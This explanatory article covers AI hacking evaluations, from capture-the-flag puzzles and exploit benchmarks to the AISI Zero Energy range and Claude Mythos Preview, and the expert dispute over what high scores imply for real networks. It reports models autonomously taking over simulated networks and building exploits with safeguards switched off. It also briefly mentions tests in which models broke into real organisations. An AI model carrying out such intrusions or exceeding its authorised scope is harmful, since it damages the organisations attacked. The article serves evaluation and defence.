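# How alarming are tests of AI hacking? The expert dispute over laboratory results and real-world security

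## What an AI hacking test measures and how a real intrusion works

In an AI hacking test, evaluators give an AI model a computer system to break into and record how far it gets. AI developers, security firms and government bodies run these tests to find out whether a model could carry out a cyberattack or help a person do so. Scores rose fast in 2025 and 2026. Security specialists disagree about how much anyone can infer from a high score about the danger to real organisations, whose networks differ from test networks in many ways.

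On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a simulated company network without human help. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started on an attack machine that could reach the network, called Zero Energy, but had no login for it. AISI told the models only their objective, which was to recover the password hash of one administrator account. A password hash is a scrambled form of the password that an intruder can often use in place of the password itself.

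Suppose the security manager of a mid-sized firm reads this news and wonders what it means for her own network. Like hers, Zero Energy had single sign-on, a separate workstation for administrators and endpoint protection, which is software on individual machines that detects suspicious activity and may block it automatically. Zero Energy had no security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors a network for intrusions and responds to them, whereas her firm pays for one. But her network has weak points that the simulation lacked, such as staff who open attachments and old servers left over from a merger. The SOC makes her network harder to take over than the test network and the weak points make it easier, and she cannot work out the net effect from the test result alone.

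Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, similarly warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds.

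### The stages of an intrusion

Many intrusions depend on a vulnerability, a flaw in software or configuration that could let someone do what the owner has forbidden. An exploit is input or code that uses a vulnerability to gain unauthorised access or control. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are separate tasks. Anthropic described its model Claude Mythos Preview as able to do both. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* later noted that other leading models could also find vulnerabilities, but that creating a working exploit was "not an automated process".

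An exploit is usually only one part of an attack. The US non-profit MITRE keeps a widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour, ATT&CK, organised by the attacker's goal at each point. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 such goals for company networks and 222 techniques for reaching them. Six stages cover most of what attackers do, though real attackers skip some and return to others.

Suppose a criminal group has picked the security manager's firm. It begins with reconnaissance, which means gathering information to use later. It finds out which of the firm's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run and who works in the accounts department. She can seldom see this happening, since much of it relies on public information, but she can limit what the group finds. The NCSC advises organisations to keep track of every internet-facing system and who owns it, remove unnecessary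 exposure, and put the remaining systems behind a corporate VPN or a login system.

The group then needs initial access. In the NCSC's latest annual report, 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four routes. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* lists them as public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and remote services. Patching blocks attacks that exploit a known flaw in an application or remote service, if the patch is installed before the attack. Known flaws are listed in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which attackers can also read, and the NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours. Stronger login methods protect against phishing and stolen passwords. A passkey, for example, is a cryptographic key that stays on the user's device, so a fake website has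 no password to collect.

If the group gets in through a clerk's laptop, it has only the clerk's permissions, so it tries to gain more. It may exploit a flaw in the operating system or find an administrator's password in a forgotten script. The manager can make this harder by giving administrator rights to few accounts and allowing those accounts to log in only from dedicated machines. If the firm keeps logs, they also record when a clerk's account suddenly gains new rights.

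Next the intruder moves from machine to machine, which is called lateral movement. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes attackers pivoting through several systems and accounts. They either install their own remote-access tools or use legitimate credentials and the tools already built into the network, which may be stealthier. The chief structural defence is segmentation, which NCSC's *Network security fundamentals* describes as dividing a network into smaller ones and controlling what traffic may pass between them, so that a clerk's laptop cannot connect to the backup server. Endpoint detection and response, the more active form of endpoint protection, also records processes, connections and data transfers on each machine. TechTarget's *How to prevent and detect lateral movement attacks* explains that it can use this record to identify infections, block them and help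 trace where they began.

In the last stage, the group copies the firm's designs, encrypts its files for ransom or stops its machinery. Defenders can still limit the damage by isolating the affected machines and restoring from backups, which works much better if the firm has tested its backups and rehearsed the procedure.

Intruders try to stay unnoticed throughout all the other stages. MITRE listed this under one heading, "Defense Evasion", until April 2026, when it split the heading in two. Stealth covers behaviour that blends in with legitimate activity and leaves the defences intact, such as logging in with a real employee's account. Defense Impairment covers interference with the defences, such as switching off a firewall. An intruder who disables a security tool can move more freely but may trigger an alert, which can expose the intrusion if someone is monitoring.

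That is the work of the SOC, which is slow and often expensive to set up. Dave Chismon of the NCSC says in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that a firm must first settle the legal issues and policies, then export data from live systems to a platform where staff can detect and sort malicious activity before they act on it. Automating the response is also difficult, because a tool that cuts off the wrong server can cause the disruption the attacker wanted. Two firms with the same products may therefore defend themselves very differently. In a statement quoted in Professional Security's *Five Eyes on AI*, the cyber agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) told company boards that having controls is not enough, and that leaders need to be confident the controls will perform in a real incident.

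### How evaluators test an AI agent

A language model by itself only produces text. Evaluators turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a surrounding program (the scaffold) executes it on an attack machine, and the model uses the output to decide what to try next. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a set-up at AISI. For tasks that needed a working computer, the models had a command line and the programming language Python. When the accumulated text of a run grew past 130,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), the model's own summary replaced the earlier part so the run could continue.

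The token budget limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. AISI has allowed 2.5 million tokens for easier tasks, 50 million for harder puzzles and 100 million for a simulated network. These figures are so large partly because the count includes input, and the model rereads much of the earlier text at every step. The budget greatly affects the score. McFadyen and colleagues argue that a failure under a tight budget may mean only that the model ran out of tokens, much as a human expert might run out of time. They add that the gap between results under small and large budgets can widen with newer models that make better use of a long run. They want evaluators to publish success rates across the full range of token budgets. Results at large budgets are informative about well-funded attackers, and results at small budgets about the rest.

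A model behaves differently each time, so evaluators repeat the test, often five or ten times. They can then report how often a single attempt succeeds or the chance that at least one of several does. If a model succeeds in 30% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The higher figure suits an attacker who can keep trying, while the lower one is closer to the odds for an attacker whose first failure alerts the target's security team.

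Scoring is usually automatic. A puzzle is scored on whether the model submits the hidden string. In the cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues drew on, the model learned whether it had succeeded but got no feedback on partial progress. On a simulated network, evaluators may also count milestones, such as the 32 in the AISI network The Last Ones. An average of 16 milestones could mean that every run stalled halfway, or that half the runs reached all 32 and the rest reached none, so a careful report also gives the number of complete takeovers.

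Evaluators commonly switch off the safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to keep its model from helping with attacks. With safeguards on, a model that refused a task would score zero, as would one that was unable to do it, and the test could not tell which had happened. Evaluators also switch safeguards off because they can fail, and because anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose files the developer has published, can run it without the developer's filters. Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. In the meantime, a score with safeguards off is not an estimate of what a member of the public could do with the released product.

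Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI describes its Zero Energy results as a minimum for what the models can do, because the same models might get further with a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guide. They might still do worse against real companies, whose systems may be harder to break into than the test target.

### From puzzles to live systems

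Tests form a rough ladder, from isolated questions to systems that people rely on:

1. In a knowledge test, evaluators question the model about hacking in a chat and give it nothing to attack.
2. A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a hacking puzzle that the model solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately weak system.
3. In an exploit benchmark, the model receives software with a vulnerability and has to produce an exploit that works.
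4. Scenario tests, such as Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, link several tasks so that each step depends on the ones before it.
5. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which people or models can practise attacks, and the simplest ranges have no defences to speak of.
6. A hardened range adds security controls such as endpoint protection, but nobody who responds to alerts.
7. A defended range adds the responders, human or automated.
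8. In work on real software, the model searches programs that organisations actually use, and the evaluators report what it finds to the makers.
9. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a real system, made to find its weaknesses.

Moving from single tasks to ranges matters because small failure rates compound. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 95% of the time, with no second chances, completes all of them in only 19% of runs. Real agents do get second chances, but single puzzles hardly test their ability to recover from their own mistakes. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models, observes that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to combine them in sequence or fix their own errors.

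Most ranges also guarantee that the model can reach its goal, which no real network does. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from the company that helped AISI to build Zero Energy, advertises environments with "known completion paths", which its staff assemble from attacks they have carried out for clients. The techniques may still be realistic. Zero Energy was unusual in having no planted route.

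People already train on ranges with live defenders. Computer Weekly describes an exercise in which teams defend a mock energy provider, with about 70 physical industrial devices and 100 virtual machines, against sustained attack by opposing teams. Testing an AI model against live defenders is laborious. Evaluators need many runs, and the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy lasted more than 15 hours. A human team that has seen the first attack is also better prepared for the second.

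### Test capability, defended networks, uplift and harm

Public discussion of these tests often treats four different things as one.

A hacking test measures what a model can do when evaluators give it an explicit instruction and a fixed budget, usually without safeguards. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra recovered the administrator's hash on Zero Energy.

Capability against a defended network is what the model can do when people detect its actions and respond. Suppose an agent logs in to a file server with a stolen administrator password. On an undefended range, this is progress. In the security manager's firm, an analyst sees the login, remembers that the administrator is on holiday, and disconnects the laptop it came from. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* said that the institute's ranges at that time had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that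 would set off alerts, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Even thresholds that sound strict can omit the defenders' response. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company rates a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model meets either of two conditions. Both refer to hardened systems or targets, but neither mentions anyone responding to the attack.

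Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI model than with the other tools available. A fraudster who cannot write exploits gains a lot if a model helps him take over a company server after free hacking tools have failed. The same model gives little uplift to a state agency that would have got in anyway and only saves an afternoon. Measuring uplift requires comparing attackers with and without the model, which AISI did not do on Zero Energy. Uplift can be large even when a model's autonomous capability is modest, for instance if it only improves the wording of phishing messages. It can also be close to zero for a very capable model whose safeguards hold. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI on further obstacles for an attacker using the Astra models, who would have to obtain initial access and then "avoid or outpace"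 any security team at work.

Harm is the loss that people and organisations suffer. Folha de Pernambuco's *Chefe da NCSC do Reino Unido afirma que o país enfrentará ataques* puts the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover's direct losses from a 2025 cyberattack at more than 260 million US dollars, with further damage to its suppliers. It does not attribute the attack to AI. The article also mentions a failed attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which the UK and EU governments blame on the Russian security service. Half a million people could have lost electricity in winter if that attack had succeeded.

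## What the experts claim and where they part

### Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview

The dispute over AI hacking tests reached the general public in April 2026, when it turned to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that few of the people arguing could try. In late March, a configuration error at Anthropic had left thousands of unpublished files open on the internet. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity* (2026) describes one of them, a draft post in which the company warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit vulnerabilities faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said it did not plan a general release. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations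 that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

The warning departed from the International AI Safety Report 2026, which had concluded only months earlier that fully autonomous attacks "remain limited". TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* summarises the report as finding that agents lost track of what they had done, ran irrelevant commands and failed to recover from simple errors.

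Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) makes the central claim that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Some readers took this to mean thousands in each. The company's examples included a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely.

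Anthropic's own researchers supplied the technical evidence. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called the model "a watershed moment for security". They had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. They also reported that engineers with no security training had set the model to work overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

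Outsiders could check little of this. The software's maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic kept the details of the rest secret. For some of them it published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that will let anyone confirm later that the company had a given document in April. Hashes don't show how serious a flaw is, so the researchers relied on outside contractors to assess severity. The contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

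Reactions came within hours. The developer Simon Willison published a post that same day titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Ingram reports in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it lucky that a public-spirited company had such a model first. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman went much further than Anthropic had, writing that if the tool became widely available, every criminal, terrorist organisation and country would be able to hack any major infrastructure system.

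The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, replied the next day in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote. On 13 April the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play by Anthropic" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026). He also granted that the new models write effective exploits without human involvement.

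### The case for treating tests as early warning

People who take the tests as a warning usually point to how quickly models are improving. When evaluators keep a test fixed and change only the model, the ease of the test cannot explain why a newer model outscores an older one. The Firefox experiment is one such comparison. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports another, in which no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year later. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run.

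Attacks also become cheaper, so a criminal group can afford many failures. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, which produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but they warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168.

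Defences improve slowly. Anthropic wrote that securing the world's infrastructure "might take years", while models were likely to advance substantially within months. A model can generate a flaw report in minutes, but a maintainer has to confirm the flaw and write a fix. Thousands of organisations then have to install the fix without breaking anything, and some old equipment cannot be patched.

If defences are slow to put in place, waiting for victims before acting leaves firms exposed for longer. Suppose a firm needs twelve months to replace its unpatchable machines, and criminals obtain a model of the kind tested nine months after the test. The firm is exposed for three months if it starts work when the result appears, but for at least twelve if it waits until other firms have been hit. If it acts early and the attacks never come, not all the money is wasted, because the firm had good reason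 to replace those machines anyway.

Those who hold all or most of this view include Anthropic's researchers, Willison, and Peter Haigh of the NCSC. Schneier accepts much of it. He wrote in April that the people panicking were "correct about the problem", even if nobody could predict the exact timeline. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research institute RAND, adds a concern about what intrusions leave behind. RAND's staff saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on a target. A company that only partly cleans up after an intrusion may therefore make the next one easier.

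### The practitioners' objections

Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC and now teaches at Oxford, told Scientific American that Mythos Preview was "a big deal", but "unlikely to prove to be the end of the world". He compared its success on AISI's weakly defended range to a forward scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Such a goal shows that the forward can kick straight, but not how many he would score in a real match.

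Critics made a similar complaint about the software tests. Marcus pointed out that Anthropic had run one test with sandboxing turned off. A sandbox confines hostile code to one part of a program or machine, so an exploit that works only without it may achieve little on an ordinary computer. The objection weakens the count of 181 Firefox exploits but not all of Anthropic's results, because Carlini and colleagues also describe a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities together and escaped two layers of sandbox.

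A second objection is that evaluators leave out defenders. Without a security operations centre to catch its mistakes, an agent loses its main reason to be careful. The RAND staff who warned about novices agree with the sceptics on this point and want evaluations to include active defenders.

Practitioners also point out that most intruders do not need brilliant exploits. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in April that the new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities", as Clarke reports in *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*. A criminal who can log in with a stolen password has little use for a flaw that survived 27 years of expert review. This is a good reason to doubt that spectacular discoveries will lead directly to breaches, but a much weaker reason for calm, because an AI agent can also try stolen passwords, and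 at far more companies than a person can.

Running an operation takes more than finding a flaw. Schneier argued in April that this currently favours defenders, who need only find a flaw to fix it, while an attacker must also build a working exploit. He expected this advantage to shrink. He also cited the security company Aisle, which reported that older, cheaper, public models could find the vulnerabilities Anthropic had publicised.

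The Aisle result became the sceptics' favourite evidence, and some of them made too much of it. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport listed four outside responses that he thought deflated Anthropic's claims, including one from Aisle's Stanislav Fort, one from the head of Hugging Face and one from Schneier. A reader replied that the Hugging Face executive had only been quoting Aisle's experiment. Schneier cites Aisle too, so three of the four responses draw on the same test. The reader also quoted Aisle's own description of that test. Aisle had given the models the vulnerable function directly, often with hints, which made the task much easier than finding the flaw in a whole codebase. Aisle acknowledged that the models would do no better, and possibly worse, if they had to search for it themselves.

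A few days later, Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie raised a better objection in Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. They wrote that the public had seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" and did not know how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. The contractors' 89% agreement with the severity ratings in the reports they reviewed does not show how often that happens. If a model reports a hundred false flaws for every real one, its user still needs a skilled person to find the real one. Schneier and Lie also suspected that the model would do worse on software unlike its training material, such as medical devices and industrial controls, unless the attacker supplied the missing expertise.

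Anthropic's researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues later wrote, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), that their main concern was the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into components of an exploit and combine those into complete attacks. In June, Epoch AI reported in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that it had found a large advance in building exploits but was unsure how much the model had advanced in finding flaws. It was unsure partly because Project Glasswing had paid for so much searching that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money, and partly because the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, had got little from Mythos Preview.

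Newport argued mainly that Mythos Preview continued an existing trend. He cited a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities it was given, and Anthropic's earlier statement that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown ones. On one well-known benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, a gain he called "solid incremental progress". The gain looks more dramatic when measured by the share of tasks the model failed, which fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Peter Swire, who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, likewise told Scientific American that many of his fellow professors considered Mythos "pretty much what was expected". They may well be right, but that gives little comfort, because people who expected rapid progress and then saw it have no reason to expect less of it next year.

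### Who gains from alarm

Nearly all the sceptical writing questions the AI companies' motives, and Marcus does so most bluntly. He summed up Anthropic's method as "scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, written in June when the company released a Mythos model with added guardrails. He noted that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous in 2019 and released it later, and that several of the people involved had since moved to Anthropic. He also noted that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the April announcement.

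Others besides developers have an interest in the dispute. Swire observed that corporate security chiefs and security vendors have "a rational incentive" to stress severe consequences even if they privately expect much milder ones. Martin added that organisations seldom lose money by predicting calamity. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consultancy Booz Allen, says that a leading model can carry out a whole attack "against a real network" and urges faster investment in AI for offence and defence, which the firm sells. On the other side, Aisle has its own system for finding vulnerabilities and benefits if customers believe they can do without Mythos. Journalists may have ties as well. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic.

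These interests affect how much anyone should learn from a claim alone, but they don't show that it is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Mythos Preview is a real breakthrough. She also thinks a company would announce a breakthrough with 90% probability if it were real and, because of the company's motives, with 60% probability if it were exaggerated. The announcement should then raise her estimate only to 60%, because she would probably have heard it either way. If an independent evaluator then runs a test that a real breakthrough would pass 90% of the time and an exaggerated one 10% of the time, a pass should raise her estimate from 60% to about 93%, and the company's motives hardly affect that second update.

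Some of the evidence on Mythos Preview is independent. Maintainers patched the OpenBSD flaw, which shows that it was real. AISI ran its own tests and reported an improvement over earlier models. Epoch AI's analysis is only partly independent, because Epoch took many of its benchmark scores from the developers' own documents. In April, readers had little evidence for the thousands of undisclosed flaws beyond Anthropic's word and its contractors' sample. Newport's advice to discount company claims "until we can independently verify" them is sensible for those flaws, but it does not justify treating the patched ones as hype.

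It also matters whether the supposed motive explains what the company did. Withholding a product forgoes sales, at least for a while, which is some evidence of sincerity. Marcus can answer that the delay lasted only two months and earned Anthropic enormous publicity. But the April announcement had already said that the company hoped to release models of this class once it had safeguards that could block dangerous outputs, so a release with safeguards did not reverse its position. The company's rapid growth is poor evidence for either side. The sceptical essay *Against Credulous AI Hype* quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin saying that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. That news came out the day before the launch, so the launch cannot have caused the rise.

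Schneier, who had called the April launch a PR play, does not think AI companies stage alarming results. In August he was asked whether developers were trying to make AI look rogue, after tests in which models had broken into real organisations. "No, there's no weird conspiracy theory going on around here," he said in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). He blamed poor security, and thought OpenAI had tried and failed to spin its own incident as a success.

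### Four separate propositions

Much of the quarrel comes from people answering different questions. At least four propositions are in play:

1. An AI model can find flaws, build exploits or take over a network in a test.
2. It could do the same against people who detect the attack and respond.
3. Attackers will use such models, soon and widely enough to do much more damage than they do now.
4. Developers, governments or defenders should take some particular action, such as restricting a model or patching faster.

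Hardly anyone named here rejects the claim about tests. The disagreement is over how the models compare. Schneier accepts that Mythos Preview is good at finding vulnerabilities but denies that it is better than other models. In June he wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the common belief in its superiority "is just not true", and that there was "something fishy" about Anthropic's data. A reader objected that he could not know this without the missing data. Epoch AI more cautiously says that the size of any advance in finding flaws is unclear, which fits the evidence better.

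Ciaran Martin and Haigh both stop short of claiming that AI has succeeded against active defenders, Haigh even after Zero Energy. Booz Allen's wording sounds like a claim of such success, but a real network does not necessarily have active defenders.

Broadly, Haigh doubts that models would beat good defenders but still expects attackers to use them successfully, because many organisations have nobody watching their networks. Swire holds a similar view with a different emphasis. He told Scientific American that Mythos would make it easier to turn vulnerabilities into exploits, but that the expected harm was "likely to be far lower" than the worst-case scenarios. Schneier is firmer about the direction and has "no doubt" that the change will come, and sooner than the world is ready for it.

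Experts who disagree about the danger sometimes agree about what to do. Marcus rejected talk of an immediate threat, yet in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* he praised Anthropic's restraint and called for government oversight of releases and an international treaty. He argued that if the public cannot tell justified panic from advertising, someone other than the company should be judging, and this reasoning does not depend on how dangerous Mythos is. Schneier and Lie, who were more worried, reached a similar conclusion. They wanted independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and access for more academics and specialists. One of their readers replied that wider access would also create more chances for abuse, the concern that led Willison to support restricting access.

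The experts mostly agree on what companies should do to protect themselves, and disagree mostly about how fast they must do it and how much they should spend. In April, while playing down the novelty of the threat, Horne told organisations to install security updates as quickly as they could. In December, after a much more alarming test, Haigh gave largely the same kind of advice and acknowledged, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilitie*, that none of it was new.

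### Who has moved since April

The NCSC has changed its public position more than any other participant. In April Horne called the models "warning shots" but did not think AI yet amounted to a national security threat. In a speech that month, he argued that such tools could strengthen defences if properly secured, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'*. Mozilla's technology chief, Bobby Holley, was even more hopeful after using Mythos Preview on Firefox, writing that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

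By September the agency sounded less hopeful. Dave Chismon argued that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow because defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. He and Schneier can both be right, since Schneier's argument in April compared the technical difficulty of finding a flaw with that of exploiting it, while Chismon compared how freely attackers and defenders can use the tools. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted at the time that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

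Two months later, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors, according to Alexander Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The agency added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The practitioners were therefore right about the methods, but attacks had increased, as others had warned. That month Horne, who in April had seen no national security threat, said in NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. After the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that progress in AI had changed their "risk calculus".

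The independent commentators changed their positions less. Marcus's tone hardened in June, when he pointed out that the world had not ended. That is a fair reply to Friedman but weak evidence about Anthropic's claim, since the company had restricted the model to delay attackers, and both its supporters and its critics would have predicted two months without a catastrophe. Schneier still criticized the companies but spoke more warmly of outside testing. In August he praised AISI's work, called a refusal to test "the stupidest thing to do", and said that everyone doing this kind of analysis needed to understand that the models were "relentlessly proactive".

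Anthropic shifted from withholding one model from the public to giving different users different levels of access. In October it announced three tiers of access for security professionals who qualify, with fewer automatic blocks on hacking tasks, and moved existing Glasswing members to the tier it calls Specialized Access.

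## Tests of single skills: puzzles and exploit benchmarks

The easiest way to find out whether a model can hack is to give it one self-contained problem, and most published scores come from such tests. The tests differ in how much evaluators tell the model beforehand and in whether they leave on the standard security mitigations, which are protections built into a program or operating system that make its vulnerabilities harder to exploit. One common mitigation, address space layout randomisation, puts code and data at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite some memory does not know which addresses to target. Mitigations work automatically and are separate from the safeguards on an AI model and from the people who monitor a network.

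### Hacking puzzles

In a capture-the-flag challenge, evaluators usually don't tell the model where the target's weakness is. Each puzzle's author decides which of the target's protections are switched on. AISI's puzzles cover skills such as attacking websites, breaking cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty. The easiest suits someone like a data analyst, who has a technical background but knows little about security. Apprentice tasks correspond to one to three years' experience in security, practitioner tasks to three to ten, and expert tasks to more than ten.

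In 2024 the best models could barely complete the beginners' tasks. On expert tasks, the success rate was zero before April 2025, and Mythos Preview has now reached 73%. That figure is an average over five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens allowed per attempt. AISI has few expert tasks. The 70-task subset it uses to compare newer models with older ones contains eight, so each one counts for 12.5 percentage points there. The rise from zero is far too large to be chance, but a gap of a few points between two models at this level means little.

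Puzzles are easier than real hacking partly because each one is designed to have a solution, so the model can assume there is something to find. An intruder looking at a company's server can't assume that and may spend days on a machine with no usable flaw. AISI also points out that even expert puzzles test skills only in isolation.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Other benchmarks use flaws from real software instead of invented puzzles. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 old vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The model receives the source code from before the repair and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The input succeeds if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

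A crash may give an attacker no control over the machine, so it doesn't count as an exploit. CyberGym's evaluators also build each program with sanitizers, checks that stop the program as soon as it misuses memory. Sanitizers make crashes easy to detect but would also stop a real exploit, so asking whether mitigations are on or off makes little sense here.

GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws when given a description of each one and 3.5% when given only the code. This supports the complaint that such tests supply information an attacker would have to find. Even with the descriptions, the best models in the original experiments reproduced only about 20%.

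Zhun Wang, who led that project, later helped build a harder test, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which starts where CyberGym stops. It gives the model the source code, a description of the flaw, and an input that already triggers it, but withholds the patch by default. The model must turn this input into an exploit that runs code without permission, and prove that it worked by reading a secret string. A second AI agent then checks the record of the run to see whether the exploit used the supplied flaw. The 898 flaws come from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel, and V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser.

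In the main experiment, mitigations were off and each model had one two-hour attempt per flaw. Mythos Preview built 157 working exploits, GPT-5.5 built 120 and Claude Opus 4.6 built 15. The researchers then switched on standard mitigations and had each model retry the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21, while Opus 4.6 failed on all 15. The mitigations therefore stopped most of the exploits, but they would not have been enough protection on their own.

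ExploitGym is less open to the objection about known solutions because its designers have no reference exploit for most of the flaws, and some flaws cannot lead to code execution at all. The models also sometimes used a different flaw from the one supplied. Mythos Preview obtained the secret this way in 69 further cases and GPT-5.5 in 90, though they may have remembered some of these flaws from old software. If these cases counted, the totals would be 226 and 210, and the two models would look almost equal. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the Mythos Preview runs were a collaboration with Anthropic and used an extra file of instructions.

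Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, chose depth over breadth. They use 41 flaws, all in V8, and give the model a description and the patch. V8's standard mitigations stay on, including its heap sandbox, which confines an attacker who has corrupted some memory to one region of it. Instead of a pass or fail, the model earns up to 16 marks as it climbs towards full control:

1. It runs the faulty code.
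2. It triggers the flaw, for example by causing a crash.
3. It gains controlled access to memory inside the heap sandbox.
4. It reads or writes memory outside the sandbox.
5. It redirects the program and runs code of its own choosing.

GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the 41 flaws, gained controlled access inside the sandbox on 13 and got outside it on two. It never ran its own code in the main experiment, though it did so once with OpenAI's agent software. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the flaws. Each figure combines the best results of three attempts. A Mythos Preview attempt cost about $204 on average.

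Supplying the patch matches a common situation, though it may sound like giving away the answer. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can read it to find out what was wrong and attack anyone who has not installed it. In the runs where Mythos Preview escaped the heap sandbox, it took about two hours on average. If criminals had a model this good, the security manager from the first example could not count on having a few days to install each browser update.

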